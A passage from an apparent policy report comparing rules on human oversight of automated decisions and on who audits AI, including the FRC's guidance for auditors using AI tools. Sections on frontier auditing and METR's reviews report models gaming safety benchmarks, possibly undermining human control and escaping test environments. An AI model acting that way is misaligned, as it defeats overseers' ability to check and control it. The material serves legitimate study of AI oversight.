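Fixed thresholds have an advantage over the US test because anyone can check the arithmetic. Their weakness is that departments answer the questions about themselves. Good mitigation answers can move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II, and some of those answers describe paperwork, such as a completed privacy assessment. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so on risk questions, a department that knows less about its own system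 can get a lower risk score.

Publication partly offsets this. Departments must post the final assessment on a government website, and at Level II and above they must also post the peer review or a summary of it. An outsider could then see that the benefit system had only just passed the 80% mark.

Compliance appears to have been patchy. In 2024 a research team under Joanna Redden at Western University counted about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, when departments had published only about 20 assessments. Many of those tools would not make or support decisions about people, so the gap overstates the problem. But the government evidently saw a compliance problem too. In a consultation before the 2025 amendment, the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* included the goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance".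 It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary of how the system meets the directive and submit it before launch.

### Singapore matches human involvement to the possible harm

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, January 2020) advises companies to estimate how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. Companies then choose whether to have a human in the loop, "over the loop" (Singapore's term for "on the loop"), or "out of the loop", where the system acts alone.

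The framework gives the example of an online shop that recommends products. A bad recommendation does little damage, so nobody needs to check it. A refused mortgage can do severe harm even if the system rarely errs, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop. Companies should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the framework has no scores or cut-offs, so two banks could assess the same system and reach different answers.

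This approach is harder to apply to AI agents, because one agent may take hundreds of steps with very different risks. In January 2026 Singapore launched a separate framework for agents that builds on the 2020 text, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start. They should also define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", in the words of FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

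The framework suggests checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments or permanent deletion of data, and when an agent behaves unusually. For a hiring agent, that would mean a checkpoint before it sends rejection emails. The framework also notes that people who approve many requests may stop reading them, and recommends training these reviewers and auditing how well their oversight works.

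None of this is compulsory. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the text as a best-practice guide. Companies do not have to report whether they follow either framework, so there is nothing like the American inventory or the Canadian assessments from which to judge compliance.

### South Korea puts the duty in a statute

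South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-impact" AI. M-25-21 uses the same term, but the Act defines it by field of use, such as health care, energy, transport, public services, hiring and loan screening. The duties apply to *AI business operators*, the organisations that develop AI or use it to offer products and services.

Under Article 34, an operator of high-impact AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The operator must also have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and documents showing what it has done to keep the system safe and reliable. It also needs a plan to, as far as technically feasible, explain the system's final result and the main criteria behind it, and summarize the training data. Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact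 or generative AI.

The Act is less specific about oversight than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It requires human supervision but does not list what supervisors must be able to do, and it does not require a person to approve a refusal. It is even weaker on impact assessments, which operators need only make an effort to carry out.

The distinction between operators and users may matter more in practice. A company that only uses someone else's AI product for its own work can count as a user, without the operator's duties. Korean civil society groups objected that this group could include hospitals, employers and banks, whose decisions affect patients, applicants and borrowers. The Act says "affected persons" should be able to get a meaningful explanation, within technical and reasonable limits, but it gives them no appeal. South Korea's data protection law fills part of this gap by letting people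 refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, or demand an explanation.

The science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so companies face none before late January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a large bank. Fines apply to operators that fail to give the required notice or disobey a government order, not directly to poor supervision. A company could therefore neglect its oversight duty, wait for a corrective order and then comply without being fined. Because the Act is less than a year old and fines are suspended, there is little enforcement evidence to show whether companies comply.

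### One refusal under five sets of rules

Suppose software recommends refusing a woman's claim for a state benefit, and an official signs the refusal after a quick look. In Canada the directive applies, and an official must make the decision if the system is rated Level III or IV. A US agency might decide that the software was not high-impact, though under OPM's reasoning a quick look shouldn't be enough to justify that. In the UK her position depends on whether the official's involvement was meaningful. South Korea's Act covers public services, but the benefits office's duties depend on whether it is an operator or a user. Singapore's framework would favour a human in the loop if the harm could be severe, but it is addressed to companies and she could not enforce it.

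| | Who must comply | When a human must decide | What organisations must disclose | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles | Nobody directly; regulators apply them through existing law | No general rule | Whatever existing law requires, plus records of central government's significant tools | People with an existing legal route |
| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | No fixed point; oversight must suit the high-impact use | A yearly inventory, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a presumed use is not high-impact | People affected by high-impact uses, "when appropriate" |
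| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | For the final decision at Levels III and IV | The impact assessment, explanations and, from Level II, the peer review | People with an existing route, which the department must point out |
| Singapore's frameworks | Nobody; the advice is for companies | When the company judges the harm serious enough, and at an agent's checkpoints | Nothing compulsory | Nobody by right, though companies are encouraged to offer a review |
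| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Organisations that develop AI or offer products and services with it | No fixed point; people must supervise high-impact AI | Advance notice of high-impact or generative AI | Nobody under the Act; data protection law covers fully automated decisions |

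## Who audits AI systems, and against what standard?

In most AI audits, the company either checks its own system or chooses and pays an outsider to do it. EU law will let the maker of a credit-scoring model assess its own product, large online platforms hire their own auditors, and AI companies decide how much an outside evaluator may see. Public audit offices are the main exception, because they have legal powers to demand documents and they report to parliaments. There are detailed standards for how a company should organise its AI work, but very few for how well a system must perform.

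### From scope to opinion

A firm that audits a bank's credit-scoring system would work through six steps:

1. *Scope.* The firm and the bank agree on what to examine: which version of the model, over what period, and whether to include the loan officers who act on its scores. An audit of the model alone would miss automation bias.
2. *Criteria.* They fix what counts as passing, for example that the error rate for women may exceed the rate for men by at most two percentage points.
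3. *Access.* With *black-box* access, the auditors can only submit test applications and read the scores. With *white-box* access, they can also inspect the model's internal workings. They may need training data, logs and interviews with staff as well.
4. *Testing.* They might rerun 5,000 old applications, change one detail at a time, and compare the officers' decisions with the scores.
5. *Evidence.* They record the results and consider who could have altered the material. A log that the bank selected and exported is weaker evidence than one the auditors extracted themselves.
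6. *Opinion.* They state whether the system met the criteria, how confident they are and what they left out.

### Criteria that nobody has written

Choosing the criteria is often the hardest part, because a system can pass one reasonable test and fail another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. A model accepts 600 of the creditworthy men and 450 of the creditworthy women, and refuses everyone else. It is fair in the sense that it accepts 75% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, but it accepts 60% of all the men and only 45% of all the women. The women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, below the four-fifths that US regulators have long used as a warning sign in hiring.

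Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies which of these figures counts, and if the bank chooses, it has a strong incentive to pick the one it passes.

In a 2024 report on AI accountability, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that evaluations presented as audits would need criteria for the auditor as well as the audit. It also quoted a proposal that auditors should be subject to professional licensing, ethical standards and independent inspection.

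The gap is wider for the most capable ("frontier") models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" them is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because it learned in training to game it.

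*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to label what an audit can establish. They run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including models used only internally. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-author Brundage describes such auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. If Cotra is right, auditors can do much less of this for loss of control than for, say, information security.

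### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment for a high-risk system. The rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For most sensitive uses, including lending, hiring and benefits, the provider carries out its own assessment. A company selling credit-scoring software to a bank, for example, would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine its own technical documentation, and confirm that it designed and monitors the product as documented. It would then sign a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to examine the model before the bank buys it, although a market surveillance authority can investigate later.

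A stricter rule applies to biometric systems, such as face recognition at a football ground. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, it may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do this work. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. AI in regulated products is assessed under the law that covers the product, so a notified body that already examines an insulin pump as a medical device would also check that it meets the AI requirements.

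A notified body has far more access than most of the evaluators described below. It can examine training and test data, demand further tests or run them itself, and obtain access to the model if other ways of verifying compliance have failed. Its certificates last up to four years for sensitive uses and up to five for products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

EU legislators justified the wide use of self-assessment by saying that product certifiers had little experience with AI. That was a sensible reason in 2024, when there were few qualified assessors, but it grows weaker as assessors gain experience. The legislators also gave the Commission the power to extend outside assessment to other sensitive uses. For now, a company that makes software for loan decisions assesses its own product, and loan applicants have to trust that it does so honestly.

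### Certifying the management, not the model

Companies that want outside certification often use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The certifier checks whether a company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. Certification usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

This does not certify any particular model. Suppose the software company's procedure requires staff to test each new version and a manager to approve any version that wrongly refuses at most 20% of creditworthy applicants. The certifier samples five versions and finds all five test reports and signatures. The company deserves its certificate, but its model could still wrongly refuse up to one in five creditworthy applicants. The certificate would be useful evidence that someone measured the error rate and took responsibility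 for accepting it.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, adding AI-specific rules on subjects including auditors' competence. Under the general standard, a certifier that advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. Such rules protect customers from the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier.

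EN 18286 is the European standard meant for providers' quality management under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Platforms and general-purpose models

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on who may audit. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from the AI systems that recommend posts and target advertisements.

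An audit firm must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the twelve months before the audit, and must not sell it any in the twelve months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. It must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical field. Its opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the firm must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not.

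The platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms such as EY and KPMG did many of the audits. The criteria remain a weak point. For instance, the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to children gives an auditor no figure for how many harmful videos a system may recommend. The platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, so the auditor may end up relying on them.

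The EU has a separate code of practice, dated July 2025, for developers of general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but signing and following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, the code asks developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. If it found no evaluator, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

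| Route | Who examines | Against what | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessment | The provider | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | One system |
| AI Act, notified body | A body that a national authority has designated | The same requirements | One system and the provider's quality management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body that the company hires | The standard's requirements for management | How the organisation runs its AI work |
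| Digital Services Act | An audit firm that the platform hires | The platform's legal duties and any codes it has joined | The platform's compliance over a year |
| Code for general-purpose models | An evaluator that the developer appoints | The systemic risks that the developer has identified | One model's capabilities and risks |

### Britain's plan to train the auditors

The UK government has tried to improve the supply of auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance built on a government survey that counted 524 firms selling such services in Britain, contributing about £1 billion to the economy. The roadmap named four problems: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the AI systems, and too little research on new methods.

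The roadmap compared three ways the government could improve quality: supporting certification of individual professionals, certification of the methods they use, or accreditation of the firms. The government favoured starting with individuals because the technical standards that certifiers and accreditors would need are still immature. It therefore planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors should receive. It also set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods.

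This could help the bank identify a competent auditor. But the roadmap does not require the bank to hire one, and even an honest auditor cannot determine from a code of ethics what error rate is acceptable.

### The White House Accord

American companies have since promised outside audits without any such groundwork. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The executives represented Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

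The two-page text calls for four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
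2. *An internal team.* Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent party assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

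The wording about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each reported that models got out of a test environment. All six signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out shared standards and good practice for AI safety. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed themselves without waiting for that.

The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think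 tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework a positive step in many ways towards self-regulation but acknowledged that it leaves other questions open.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

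| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team for monitoring model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

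Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also odd, because the companies must hire auditors up to a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. Those standards are "internal", so each company may end up writing the criteria for its own audit.

The auditor's role has also shifted a little. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". If an auditor's daily monitoring becomes one of the controls, somebody else should audit that monitoring.

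### Who is allowed to audit?

The Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises these omissions and warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion on them. It could also accept a narrow scope, and customers might mistake its limited findings for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality reviews.

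Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would favour its services over those of unaccredited rivals. The audit firm A-LIGN has a similar interest. Its Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. The firms are still right that the Accord lacks the definitions, as anyone who reads it can see. Their interest matters more in judging the remedy. A strict accreditation rule could admit large compliance firms with little experience of frontier models and exclude small research groups that know the models well. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the skills the work needs.

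State law provides some of the outside checking that the Accord leaves to the companies. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks and concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluators.

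### What METR could see at Anthropic

Even a well-qualified evaluator depends on what the developer reveals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its Claude models. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment is the problem of models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes and did not alter METR's conclusions.

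The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but they could not check whether that evidence was complete. To their credit, they disclosed this limit and the veto at the top of the review.

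The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. It argued that evaluators can examine material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, then share reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

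On 5 November METR published a review of a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research itself, drawing on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could now disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. METR had made a similar disclosure in its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

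Critics doubt that access is enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The October review shows that METR will publish unwelcome findings despite those ties. It does not show that METR has authority independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic permitted its publication.

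### Grading an audit's independence

Rather than call an auditor simply independent or not, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three questions:

- *Who controls the auditor?* Self-review scores 0, and another team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation that the company pays scores 2. An auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3.
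- *What do the auditor and the system share?* This matters when the auditor is itself an AI system. One built on the same family of models is likely to miss the same faults, so it scores low. A person who repeats the check by hand scores 3.
- *Who could have altered the evidence?* The agent's own account scores 0, and logs under the provider's control score 1. Records that nobody can change unnoticed after sealing score 2. Records that nobody could have fabricated beforehand either score 3.

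The audit's grade is the lowest of the three scores. An audit by an expensive outside firm would receive a 1, regardless of the firm's reputation, if it relied on logs from the company.

An AI auditor that shares components with the system it audits may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%. If the misses are perfectly correlated, it is 20%, and the auditor catches nothing the system missed.

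Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If the opinions of *n* auditors have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

The paper also models a typical internal audit that uses a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs. In the model, the audit finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind that figure, including a 90% share of common failures, so it illustrates the danger rather than measuring it.

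Under these rules, METR's October review would score at most 1, because Anthropic controlled all the evidence. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". That review would score very low on shared components, even if it was perceptive, because Claude belongs to the same family as the models under assessment.

The grade covers only independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces "well-attested irrelevance". A perfectly sealed log may also cover only part of what happened, so they want auditors to state what each important record leaves out. Their scheme would supplement the Accord well, since the Accord requires independence without defining it, but companies would still need criteria for the systems themselves.

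### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was one of the first places to require outside audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

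The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might face a discrimination claim. The auditor need not check whether the tool picks good employees or disadvantages older or disabled applicants.

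The law's definition also excludes many employers. It covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, but under the city's rules a tool does this only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters should weigh the score equally with an interview does not need an audit.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use the tools it covers and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider cannot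 tell compliance from violation, which is the problem the title refers to.

The New York State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but few applicants complain about software they do not know about, and it had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

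### What public auditors have found

Public audit offices avoid several of these problems. A government department cannot choose or dismiss its state auditor, who can publish without the department's permission. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on auditing in other high-risk industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits of advanced AI, especially those needing deep access to a model. They thought private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits more efficiently.

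In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies used for tasks such as assessing benefit claims, checking passport photographs and predicting crime. It used a framework of criteria it had already published, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely.

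Using fixed criteria and legal access, the court found serious faults in six of the nine algorithms it audited, all of which were already in use. The sample was too small to represent the whole government and was not chosen at random, but the result is a reason to doubt unaudited assurances about the government's other algorithms.

Later audits looked more at records than at the systems themselves. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the inventories had gaps or errors. The Netherlands Court of Audit returned to the subject in October 2024 and counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems and had entered only 5% in the public register of algorithms.

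The Australian National Audit Office (2025) found a similar gap at the Australian Taxation Office, where 74% of the AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. The tax office had a policy requiring these assessments, so the auditors could at least hold it to its own rule without deciding how accurate or fair a tax model has to be.

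## How must auditors of company accounts oversee the AI they use?

A financial audit gives *reasonable assurance* that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. That is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, because auditors test samples and use judgement instead of checking every transaction.

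Neither the UK nor the US has a binding auditing standard written specifically for auditors' use of AI. General standards hold the audit firm and the partner in charge responsible for the audit, whatever tools their staff use, and regulators and professional bodies add guidance. The most detailed is *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published in March. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called it the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator and stressed that "the human auditor is always accountable".

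### Where a tool can go wrong

The guidance covers large language models, which read and write text using patterns learned from training data, and agentic systems, which use such models to pursue a goal over several steps. The FRC defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews" a running system's work, which allows for very different degrees of involvement. With a simple tool, the auditor prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. With an agentic system, the auditor may only set the goal, supply information and step in at chosen points. An auditor can therefore be in the loop without seeing most of what the system does. The EU's experts of 2019 would probably have called this role "on the loop".

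The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three:

- *Deficient output*: the tool gets something wrong. A language model may invent facts, leave things out, distort their meaning, reason badly or contradict itself.
- *Misuse of output*: the tool is right, but the auditor misreads the result. If a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, an auditor might take this for a summary of the whole contracts and miss an obligation that the accounts should show.
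- *Non-compliant methodology*: the firm's own audit method lets staff rely on the tool more than auditing standards allow, even when the tool works and staff follow their instructions.

People can cause deficient outputs too. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and then add up the results. Nobody checks whether several controls share a weakness, so the overall assessment is too favourable. In another, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background and the tool relies on facts that are no longer true. Agentic systems can also drift from their goal as they work, because they repeatedly compress their instructions to save space.

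The third and least obvious risk is that a firm overestimates the evidence a tool provides. A tool might scan all 40,000 of a company's sales invoices and rate each as normal or unusual, while the traditional test takes 50 invoices and matches each to a delivery note and a payment. A "normal" rating is much weaker evidence about any single invoice than a signed delivery note, even though the tool covers every invoice. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two tests numerically. It asks only that a firm's method doesn't overstate what the tool has shown and that the audit as a whole meets the standards.

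### How more of one safeguard can justify less of another

The FRC groups remedies for deficient output into four categories, the first of which is *design*. A firm can split a large task into smaller ones, make the tool cite its sources, give it a calculator for sums, or have a second model check the first. The FRC thinks even the same model can usefully review its own work if it receives different instructions, but Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations on shared errors suggest that this check is less useful than it seems.

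The second remedy is *certification*, the firm's internal process for approving a tool for a particular use. It is separate from the outside certification of AI management systems. Audit firms usually cannot inspect the data on which a vendor trained its model, so certification depends heavily on testing outputs, including unusual cases and known weaknesses. A firm may certify a tool again after an update or when someone proposes a new use for it.

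*Staff education and governance* covers training and rules on when and how to use the tool. For instance, a firm might require auditors to choose prompts from a library that specialists have written and tested. The last remedy is *human review and oversight*.

A firm uses professional judgement to decide how much to do under each heading, and what it does under one affects how much is appropriate under another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, they may review its outputs less thoroughly. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a less reliable guide to the results they will get, so a fuller review may be appropriate.

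The FRC also lets firms tolerate some faulty outputs if the audit as a whole becomes safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a manual procedure catches half of all misstatements, while an AI procedure catches 80% when it works but fails completely one time in ten. The AI procedure catches 72% on average (0.9 × 0.8), so it is the better choice despite its failures. This reasoning is sound because an audit isn't expected to be perfect, but a firm can only make the comparison if it has some idea of both detection rates.

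### Reviewing a result and overseeing a process

The FRC uses *review* to mean checking a tool's final output. The reviewer needs enough expertise to spot a mistake and should ask whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what the audit team knows about the company. This may involve forming an independent view first, for example by listing the company's main risks before looking at the tool's list.

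*Oversight* applies to agentic tools and takes place while they are still working, at *control points*. A control point might come when an intermediate result is ready, when the tool is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time. The auditor may read the intermediate result, authorise the next step or choose a different one.

For example, an agent testing supplier invoices might plan the test, pick a sample, match the invoices to orders and write a conclusion. If it leaves out foreign suppliers when planning, an auditor who checks the plan can correct the mistake within minutes, but one who sees only the conclusion may not notice that the test covered the wrong invoices. Baum and Laux call a control point a "gate" if the agent must wait there for approval.

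The audit firm chooses the control points, and the FRC does not set a minimum number. The FRC expects the choice to reflect the main risks of error, how far oversight would reduce them, and the harm to the audit if a mistake went unnoticed.

### Board minutes that the auditor still has to read

The FRC works through two hypothetical tools. The first summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, which auditors often read to find out where the accounts might be wrong. The tool divides the minutes into passages with fixed labels, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. The firm's specialists write the prompts, in which they tell the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear and to cite the passage behind every statement.

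Even so, the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor must look more closely at cited passages that conflict with the team's understanding of the company or affect the team's view of the risks.

The tool can direct the auditor to the passages that matter and may pick up a theme that a tired reader would miss, such as a dispute mentioned briefly in five separate meetings. It probably doesn't save much time. The firm in the example considered building a more complex system that might have removed the need to read all the minutes, but it doubted that current models would be consistently good enough and judged that reading the minutes was more efficient.

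### Contracts that nobody checks one by one

The second tool helps to test revenue. Auditors usually examine a sample of sales contracts to see whether the company has recorded its income correctly, and this tool chooses the sample:

1. It splits each contract into labelled passages.
2. A language model extracts terms that may signal a risk. Some are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract.
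3. The model evaluates the terms that need judgement, for instance whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once.
4. A separate component turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
5. Auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

The auditor checks whether the tool's overall output fits the team's understanding of the company, and can see which risk signals led the tool to select a contract. The firm does not require anyone to check whether the tool classified each contract correctly. The tool is supposed to refer a term to the auditor when its extraction or evaluation is uncertain. While testing the selected contracts, the team must stay alert for signs that the tool is misclassifying them.

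### Why the FRC accepts both arrangements

The auditor relies directly on the summary of the minutes to understand the company, so an omission there could distort the plan for the rest of the audit. Checking the summary also takes little effort, because a person can read a year's minutes. Auditors test every contract the contract tool selects, so they will discover most of those it flagged wrongly. Reading all the others as well would defeat the purpose of taking a sample.

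Auditors must also compare the contract tool with the sample they would otherwise choose. Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 contracts carry a high risk of misstated revenue. If auditors would normally pick 120 contracts and catch 30 of the risky ones, a tool that picks 120 and catches 70 is a large improvement, even though it misses 30. Lowering the tool's threshold might add 80 contracts, 15 of them risky. The FRC expects a firm to set the threshold by working back from the assurance it needs, after allowing for its other tests of revenue.

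The contracts that the tool misses remain a weak point because nobody opens them as part of this procedure. Referral also depends on the model flagging its own uncertainty, and the FRC warns that models can sound confident when they are wrong. Its hypothetical firm tests the tool on deliberately ambiguous contracts before approving it, to see whether the model refers them. This is a good precaution, but it cannot cover every kind of contract the tool will process.

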